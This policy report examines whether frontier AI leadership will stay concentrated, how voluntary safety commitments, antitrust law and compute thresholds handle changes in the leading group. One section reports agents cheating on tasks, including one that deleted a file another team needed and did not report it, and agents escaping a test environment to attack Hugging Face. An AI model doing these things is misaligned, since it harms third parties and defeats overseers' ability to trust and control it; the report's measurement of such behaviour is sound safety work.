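These companies are far behind the leading group, and producing one top-five model would not secure a lasting place in it. Reflection's first open-weight model, released in October, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' index when a model needed 54 to place fifth. Some also depend on firms they hope to catch. Reflection rents computing power for $150 million a month from SpaceX, which makes Grok, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Google is the founding investor and cloud partner of Discovery Loop. Gil expected that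 companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines might be acquired.

Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) argues that the eventual winner may be a company that doesn't exist yet. Google, whose browser eventually won, didn't exist when Netscape and Microsoft were fighting over web browsers in the mid-1990s. But Chrome came out in 2008, 13 years after Netscape listed its shares. The same interval from ChatGPT's release ends in 2035, four years after this forecast does. Incumbents also sometimes survive upheavals in technology. Bain (2025), a consultancy, finds that several technology giants have kept their lead for 15 years or more, which it attributes to their ability to reinvent their businesses.

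### A financial bust followed by takeovers

In November 2026 investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off. From October 6 to November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Part of Nvidia's fall was due to a scandal that briefly left the company without its chief executive.

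The financing looks more fragile than the products. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the big US cloud companies spent more cash this year than their operations generated. They increasingly borrow the difference. The bank quotes forecasts that the largest technology firms' capital spending could total $5.5 trillion by 2030, and warns that lenders may lose money even if AI transforms the economy. Demand eventually caught up with the networks built in the telecom boom of the late 1990s, but many of the companies that built them were gone by then.

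OpenAI appears to be the most exposed of the leading three. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) reports that the company cut a planned fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and still had trouble closing it. Its operating loss was $13.5 billion in the third quarter, so $20 billion would cover less than five months of such losses, or longer if some of the loss is non-cash costs such as shares given to staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Companies valued at over a trillion dollars can usually raise money on some terms, so these problems suggest slower growth more than collapse.

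Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing and is in a much stronger position. Its shares rose on November 25 while those of AI infrastructure companies continued to fall (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At its peak in the early 1870s, it took nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). The industry consolidated after the panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track (Princeton CITP, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*).

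The railroad precedent supports Wheeler on direction but not on speed, because that consolidation took about three decades. Many towns must have had just one railroad, but national concentration was less extreme than it sounds. If the seven groups were equal in size, they would have contributed only about 635 points to a national HHI.

The effect of a takeover on concentration depends on the buyer. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, one member of the leading group would change owners, but the group would stay the same size. If Google bought Anthropic, the concentration index for computing power among the five large American developers would rise from about 2,200 to 3,200. Antitrust agencies would probably oppose such a purchase, but they might accept it if the developer would otherwise go bankrupt.

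### Cheap equivalent models

If free, open-weight models matched the best paid ones, the leaders could no longer earn back their training costs. There is no clear sign of that happening. Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months. Its more recent estimate, for models since January 2026, is four months.

So far the strongest price competition has come from within the leading group. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Price competition like this reduces profits and may push out weaker members, but it doesn't allow just any developer to join the group.

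A Chinese developer could also take first place. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* describes this as possible and cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader in July. But Chinese models have always been at least four months behind on Epoch AI's index, so a lasting Chinese lead by 2028 would be a sharp break from that pattern.

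### Intervention by governments

Governments can displace a leading developer or help it stay ahead. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, writes that Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models on June 12, 2026. Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) makes the same point about American power later that month. A long cutoff would move European customers to other developers, including Chinese ones, even though Anthropic's models would be no less capable.

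Public money could protect incumbents instead. The economist Sharma criticizes talk of the US government taking stakes in leading AI companies, arguing that such stakes would weaken market discipline. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare to refuse a rescue if the boom collapses. Governments also back newcomers, as Britain's Sovereign AI fund did when it invested in Ineffable Intelligence. I can't tell which effect will be larger, so I widen the ranges below to account for intervention but leave their midpoints unchanged.

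### One developer far ahead

Since 2023, only GPT-4 has held first place for nearly a year. By July 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' index came from three different developers and were three points apart. Claude Fable 5's lead had shrunk from four points to one in about five weeks.

The frontier may be moving faster. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts the best score at 174 in November 2026, up from about 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June. If the two versions of the index are comparable, the best score rose about 13 points in less than six months, roughly double the previous pace. Globaia also counts 12 changes of leader between developers since March 2023, so the faster progress has not come from one firm alone. Feedback from AI-accelerated research could concentrate it in one firm.

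### Gahntz's four scenarios

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | Generic AI: many suppliers, as with drugs after their patents expire | Brent Crude AI: a few huge producers of a standard product |
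| Distinct models | Specialized Frontiers: different leaders in different fields | Big AI: a few giants with the best general models |

Frontier AI at the end of 2026 is somewhere between Big AI and Brent Crude AI, because leading models are very expensive to build but only partly interchangeable. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the leading developers' valuations, and that chip and computing suppliers win in every scenario. Nvidia did far worse than Anthropic in the markets in November, but a few weeks of share prices aren't enough to settle a claim about the next decade.

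His scenarios describe where profits and power end up, but neither axis covers whether the same firms stay in place, which safety planners also need to know. Big AI, for example, could mean the same three developers until 2031 or a different three every other year.

### Probabilities for 2028 and 2031

The estimates below are original to this report. They count the developers whose best model is at most six months behind the world's best. For August 2026, this rule gives the same eight firms as the ten-point rule.

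- **One dominant developer:** nobody else has been within six months for at least a year.
- **A stable few:** two to ten developers are within six months, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Others may have joined or left.
- **A changing few:** two to ten developers are within six months, but at least one of those three is missing.
- **Many:** more than ten developers are within six months.

| Outcome | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
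|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | 10% (5–15%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| A stable few | 50% (35–60%) | 20% (10–35%) |
| A changing few | 30% (20–45%) | 45% (30–55%) |
| Many | 10% (5–20%) | 15% (5–25%) |

Readers can redo the table by choosing the chances of one dominant developer and of many, then splitting the remainder by the chance that all three firms stay. For 2028, the remainder is 80 percent and the chance that all three stay is 64 percent, which gives 51 percent, which I rounded to 50. For 2031, the remainder is 65 percent and the chance is 32 percent, which gives 21 percent. The ranges for the two middle rows come from the slower and faster exit rates.

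The top and bottom rows are judgments. GPT-4's was the only long lead in four years, so dominance by 2028 is unlikely but not far-fetched. By 2031, automated research will have had longer to widen a gap. No August or year-end count since 2024 has put the group at more than eight members. FutureSearch's forecasts would add about two by 2031, while rising costs and takeovers would remove some.

Revenue will probably remain more concentrated than capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue shares alone kept the industry's HHI above the US threshold in mid-2026, so the index could stay high even with a dozen capable developers.

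### What should move the estimate

- **Anthropic's lead lasts until June 2027.** That would be the first lasting change in capability since GPT-4. It would confirm that the market was still unsettled in 2026, without showing whether it has settled since.
- **One of the three falls more than six months behind for a year.** The estimate for a changing few should then rise sharply, since fallen leaders in other markets rarely came back. Meta's return in 2026 shows that it can happen in AI.
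- **OpenAI's funding.** If it closes its $20 billion round and lists in the first half of 2027, a stable few becomes likelier. A sale or a deep cut in training would do the opposite.
- **Credit conditions.** Croucher suggests watching the cloud companies' spending plans, their free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders demand on their debt. Trouble there would affect several developers at once.
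- **A new laboratory reaches the top five before 2029.** FutureSearch gives even Safe Superintelligence only about a one-in-four chance of this, on the same interpolation. One success would favor a changing few, and two or three would favor many.
- **The lag of open-weight models.** A fall from four months to one or two would raise the chance of many developers, while a rise to eight or more would lower it.
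- **A developer stops releasing its best models.** Public rankings would then become a poor guide to who leads, and the chance of one dominant developer should go up even if the published scores stay close.

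## Voluntary safety commitments when the leading developers may change

Newcomers to the frontier can weaken a voluntary safety commitment without anyone breaking a promise. This has already happened. All four developers in the leading group at the end of 2022 signed the first major set of commitments in July 2023. By August 2026 the group had grown to eight, and the four newcomers had not signed.

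### Who has promised what

In that first set, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. They agreed, for example, to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to protect the parameters of unreleased models, and to report what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine later signatories. Eight, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

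The July version applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. If "current" moves with the frontier, the July wording covers a signatory only when its new model would be the most powerful in the industry. The September wording still covers a company that has fallen behind.

The second set of commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from May 21, 2024, and more companies had joined by February 2025. The original 16 included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to a UK government press release, they promised in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

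Many of the same companies then published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve, only five of which came from developers in the August 2026 leading group. Most of the others came from companies further from the frontier, such as Cohere and G42.

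The newest commitments let outside evaluators work inside a developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

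| Developer in the August 2026 leading group | White House | Seoul | Own framework by December 2025 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | None known |
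| Alibaba | No | No | No | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | None known |

Most of the leading developers that have not signed international safety commitments are Chinese, though two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a Chinese industry body's commitments in December 2024. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has joined an international set, but in August 2026 it was just outside the leading group.

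### Whether the signatories kept their promises

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their coauthors. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). The average was 53 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

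Companies scored especially badly on protecting model parameters. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67 percent, which limits the average to 21 percent. A zero doesn't prove poor security, because the researchers counted only public evidence and a company may have good reason to keep its defenses secret.

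The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group averaged 45 percent. The difference partly reflects who joined, since promises about frontier models don't suit a business software company such as Salesforce very well. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that new signatories will do as much as the first ones.

Stelling and colleagues instead graded the text of the twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent. The typical framework did not provide for a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

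These results are compatible with the much higher White House scores. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had acted, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much companies' written policies commit them to do. A developer can easily keep a weak promise, such as one to "consider" a pause. The framework study also can't show whether a company's internal practices are safer or more careless than its policy suggests.

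Developers also fell short of an early commitment made in Britain. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How promises weaken and come to depend on rivals

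Companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from a commitment.

*Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of these policies to see which changes the companies disclosed. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains an earlier commitment on deleting a model's parameters. The company had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but it did not mention that one. It described its new promises as difficult but achievable in the current environment, and separately listed the risks it thinks the whole industry must address. *Silent Revision* also contrasts an old passage about periodic tests by renowned outside experts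 with a later, much more general statement that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

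There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's refusal to offer it may protect nobody, and a promise with no exceptions could send customers to a less careful developer. But these clauses also give the least careful leading developer some influence over the others' safeguards, and that developer may be a newcomer that never promised anything.

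If each rival had a 5 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of releasing a system that triggers the clause, a developer with two rivals would have about a 10 percent chance of being freed from its requirements in a given year. With seven rivals, as in August 2026, the chance would be about 30 percent. These clauses therefore become weaker as the leading group grows, even if all the original signatories stay in it.

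*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several forms of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two, largely because companies can revise them on their own and competition rewards those that do. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to AI as strained on only one. These ratings are qualitative judgments, but they agree with the two scoring studies' findings about the documents.

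### What turnover does to coverage

Take five leading developers that have all made the same promise. Two drop out and two newcomers replace them. If each newcomer signs with probability 0.7, the chance that the promise still covers all five is

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Average coverage falls much less. The promise would cover an average of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4 of the five developers, or 88 percent. That may provide most of the benefit of a promise to report accidents. A promise to withhold dangerous models needs every capable developer, so the 0.49 probability of covering all five is more relevant there.

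The calculation assumes that the newcomers decide independently. If both respond to the same government pressure and always make the same choice, the answer is 0.7.

A signing probability of 0.7 looks too high. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI joined the leading group for the first time between the end of 2022 and August 2026, and only xAI signed the Seoul commitments. Adding one success and one failure, as for the earlier small samples, changes the estimate from one in four to two in six. If each new developer has a one-third probability of signing, the chance of still having full coverage after two replacements is only 11 percent.

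Newcomers don't have to replace anyone, either. Developers that had not been in the group two years earlier recently joined it at a rate of about one a year. If each signs with probability p, the chance that a promise which starts with full coverage still has it after t years is

exp(−(1 − p)t)

| Chance that a newcomer signs | Full coverage after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 61% |
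| 70% | 55% | 22% |
| 33% | 26% | 4% |

The formula slightly underestimates coverage, because a newcomer that refused to sign might later drop out of the leading group. The Seoul commitments didn't have full coverage to begin with, since three of the eight leading developers never signed.

In the forecast's most likely outcome for 2028, a small, stable group of developers leads the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain in that group and their promises continue to apply, but the share of the group covered by such promises could still fall. If one developer pulls far ahead, its promises matter more than everyone else's, and it can no longer use the excuse that a rival is about to overtake it. Voluntary commitments would be hardest to extend to every frontier developer if there were more than ten.

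The embedded evaluators are more exposed to changes in the leading group because only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are known to have them. At the exit rate used in the forecast, the chance that both stay in the group is 74 percent through 2028 and 47 percent through 2031. METR works with both, so it could take its methods to a newcomer, but it would need the newcomer's permission.

### Why it matters which firm leads

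Developers' models differ greatly in how they behave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

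| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 runs like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times, Claude Fable 5.2 about 41 times and Grok 4.7 about 509 times. A change of leader could therefore greatly affect safety even if both developers have signed the same commitments, as SpaceXAI and Google did in Seoul.

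The table also shows that a single developer's models can vary widely. Google's two entries differ almost eightfold, and Anthropic cut its rate by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Measurement error is also large. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so Gray Swan's results can't reliably rank Anthropic against Google's best model.

Developers' safety rankings depend on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, months before GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score on cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

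### What US law lets rivals agree to

Antitrust law limits rivals' ability to make a binding agreement not to undercut one another on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without hearing any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety by itself may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

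*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers how the law would treat different kinds of cooperation. Testing one another's models, sharing reports of accidents and building joint evaluations are unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's public models in 2025. Coordinated pauses are legally riskier because they restrict output. Felstead assesses four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

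| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any party's model fails a safety test | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |
| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses when it reports a failure anywhere | Uncertain, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
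| Legal requirement | The government orders the pause | None for complying |

Of the three voluntary versions, the shared auditor is also best suited to turnover, because a newcomer could join by signing one contract with the auditor and existing members would not have to renegotiate theirs.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping would require the other company's consent and could become an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter also doesn't define which projects qualify, and its only example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

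Safety agreements that cover more of the leading developers face greater antitrust risk. Until December 2024, federal guidelines offered a "safety zone" for research collaborations that left at least three independent rivals doing similar work. A pact between two of the eight leading developers might have qualified, but one among all eight would not have. Another safety zone required a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone take in about 60 percent of the industry's revenue.

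### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the pace of AI progress a warning sign "that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. He also asked for an American antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also backed it. An American waiver would not resolve the antitrust question abroad, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

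Within days, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public comments, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

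According to Felstead, the law requires the plaintiffs to show an agreement, not just similar conduct by rivals. Amodei's request for permission suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on a pace. Altman's promise to match Anthropic helps the plaintiffs more because it sounds like one company accepting another's offer. But the promise was about evaluators, and giving METR access to a company's building doesn't restrict output.

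The dispute over an antitrust exemption is partly about how much protection safety work needs. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most collaboration, but that legal uncertainty still discourages it. Two laws offer precedents for a narrow fix. A 1993 law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages. But it excludes restrictions on output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without antitrust liability. Felstead supports a similar exemption, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, for sharing information about risks from frontier models.

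Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker than legislation, though it can't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

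Turnover strengthens the case for a narrow exemption over a broad one. A narrow exemption for sharing information about dangerous abilities can include any developer that reaches the frontier. A broad one that lets today's leaders set a common pace could protect their positions and might not slow the frontier for long. Moonshot, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, was about four months behind in August 2026. If the five Seoul signatories in the leading group had paused then and Moonshot had continued at the same speed, it would have caught up by the end of the year, though it might have taken longer without new American models to learn from.

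### Promises that newcomers inherit

A voluntary scheme can't force a new developer to sign, but companies the developer needs, such as its chip supplier, cloud provider, investors and large customers, can insist on it. Suppose half of all newcomers depend on a company that insists, and the other half sign with probability 0.7 as before. Each newcomer then has an 85 percent chance of being covered, and the chance of full coverage after two replacements rises from 49 to 72 percent.

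Cloud and chip suppliers are in the strongest position to set safety terms, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power. A cloud contract could require any customer training a very large model to publish a framework and admit an outside evaluator. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all signed the White House commitments, so they could reasonably ask customers for similar ones. Setting terms separately would be legally safer, since a joint refusal to supply a developer could look like an illegal boycott. Cloud companies would still be tempted to relax their terms to compete with each other, and a Chinese developer using Chinese chips and data centers would not be subject to them.

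Investors can act earlier. The new laboratories in FutureSearch's forecast had raised up to $8 billion each, although none was likely to have a frontier model before 2031. An investor could make a safety framework a condition of the first large round, when the founders most need the money and give up little by agreeing. Investors also want a quick return, so the contract should give an outside party some say in whether the investors can waive the condition.

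Large customers already have some leverage because many of them pay more than one developer. A bank could refuse any developer's agent that cheats in 5 percent or more of runs on an independent test. Enforcing a limit that low would take more runs than Gray Swan's test used, given the wide interval for Claude Opus 5.5. Customers are also better placed to demand reliable agents than to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, and they have no influence over a model that its developer never sells.

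Someone has to check all these conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. If auditors used one public standard, a cloud company or customer could accept the same kind of report from an unfamiliar developer as from OpenAI. As a simpler first step, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly, six months after signing, on what they have done about each promise. They also recommend separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain, so that a chip maker doesn't sign promises meant for a model developer.

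Safety commitments should also survive a sale or a mass departure. Inflection signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff the next year. Microsoft had signed too, so little was lost, but a company without commitments could have hired the same people and gained the same knowledge. A developer can bind a future buyer by writing its safety duties into its license and investment contracts. It is much harder to bind employees who leave to start a rival, so conditions set by the rival's investors matter more.

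Clauses that allow exceptions based on what rivals do also need limits. A developer could agree not to relax a safeguard until an outside evaluator confirms that a competitor has released a comparable system without it. The exception would expire after, say, 90 days unless the evaluator renewed it, so that one reckless newcomer couldn't permanently lower everyone else's standards.

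## Choosing whom safety regulation should cover

A law can bind a new developer that has made no commitments, but lawmakers have to define in advance which developers it covers. A definition based on today's leaders may miss the next developer to reach the frontier, while a broader one may cover hundreds of harmless firms and waste the time of a regulator's few experts.

### The legal tests in December 2026

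Most proposals single out a class of especially advanced models, but they define it differently. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, President Biden's 2023 executive order covered "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the two terms are not synonyms.

| Law | Whom it covers | Status |
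|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations; the European Commission can also designate models below that line | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only if the firm and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force since January 2026 |
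| New York's RAISE Act | After amendment, essentially California's two tests | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

In California, every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The laws differ in how easily officials can update them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it puts the law into practice, and adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York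 and Illinois.

No federal statute regulates frontier developers as a class. President Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement as of December 2.

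That could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one expert who expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass and another who thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. According to Lawfare, its rules would bind all frontier developers, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Applying those rules would still require a definition of "frontier developer."

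### How a compute threshold ages

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the basic case for compute thresholds. For a given type of model, training computation correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

How well a compute threshold exempts startups depends on where it is set. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is still out of reach for most startups, but a well-funded one could easily cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

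Two trends make any fixed computation threshold less accurate over time. Training computation at the frontier has been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier today will, in two years, cover many models far behind the frontier, including those trained with a sixteenth of the leader's computation. If better methods also halve the computation needed to train a model of a given quality every eight months, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models with an eighth of the computation, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss such models.

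*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, set to cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. The number of companies covered would be smaller in each case, since most developers release several models. But under a moving threshold, a developer can't be sure whether it is covered without knowing how much computation its rivals have used.

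Thresholds can also miss a leading model. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that training took about 7 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, below California's threshold of 10²⁶, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, above it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at about 10²⁵, is almost exactly at the EU's threshold. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer in California if any other model it has trained passed 10²⁶, but the duty to report on a new frontier model would not apply to GPT-5.

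### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Its main example of a failing model-based rule is SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold for training computation, and a later version covered only models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million.

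That same month OpenAI released its first o1 models, which give better answers when they spend more computation on each question. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly below the threshold. Caputo (2025) raised the related worry that rules built around pretraining, the first and once by far the largest stage of training, would weaken as developers relied on it less.

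Even measuring training computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the work of generating artificial training data, failed runs that engineers restart, and learning that continues after release. If a covered model helps discover a way to train with much less computation, should the next model be covered too? Lawmakers could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

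Testing directly for dangerous abilities seems better, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to order a federal definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that these properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. If the law covers developers only once they find a dangerous ability, they also have a reason not to look for one.

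A capability test defined relative to the frontier, like the EU's, can also miss dangerous models once newer ones overtake them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2028, even if it is far behind the frontier by then.

A rule about the properties of each model would miss some risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

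Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if internal controls fail. A drug already on the market, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. This is why American law regulates many financial firms as firms but approves drugs one by one.

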